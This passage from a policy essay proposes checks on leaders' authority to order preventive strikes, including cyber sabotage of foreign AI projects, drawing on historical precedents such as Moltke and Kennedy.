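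Leaders could also require anyone who warns against delay to say how much would be lost by waiting a day, a week or a month, and how sure they are. Moltke never told Bethmann either of these things. Leaders should also ask how long an attack would set the rival back and what the attackers would do next. General Sweeney's warning about the Cuban missiles helped Kennedy because it answered a question of this kind.

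Limits on delegated authority are the hardest safeguard to design. A president could reserve the decision to sabotage any foreign AI project and require personal approval before Cyber Command enters the control systems of a major data center. If that approval expired after a few months, officers would have to make their case again. Cyber Command would lose some chances to get into a network as a result.

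Rules of this kind also need a means of enforcement, which Eshkol's agreement with Dayan lacked. A president could require a second official, outside the chain of command, to confirm an order to strike before anyone carried it out. That would guard against a defense secretary or commander acting alone, but not against a president who had already decided to attack.
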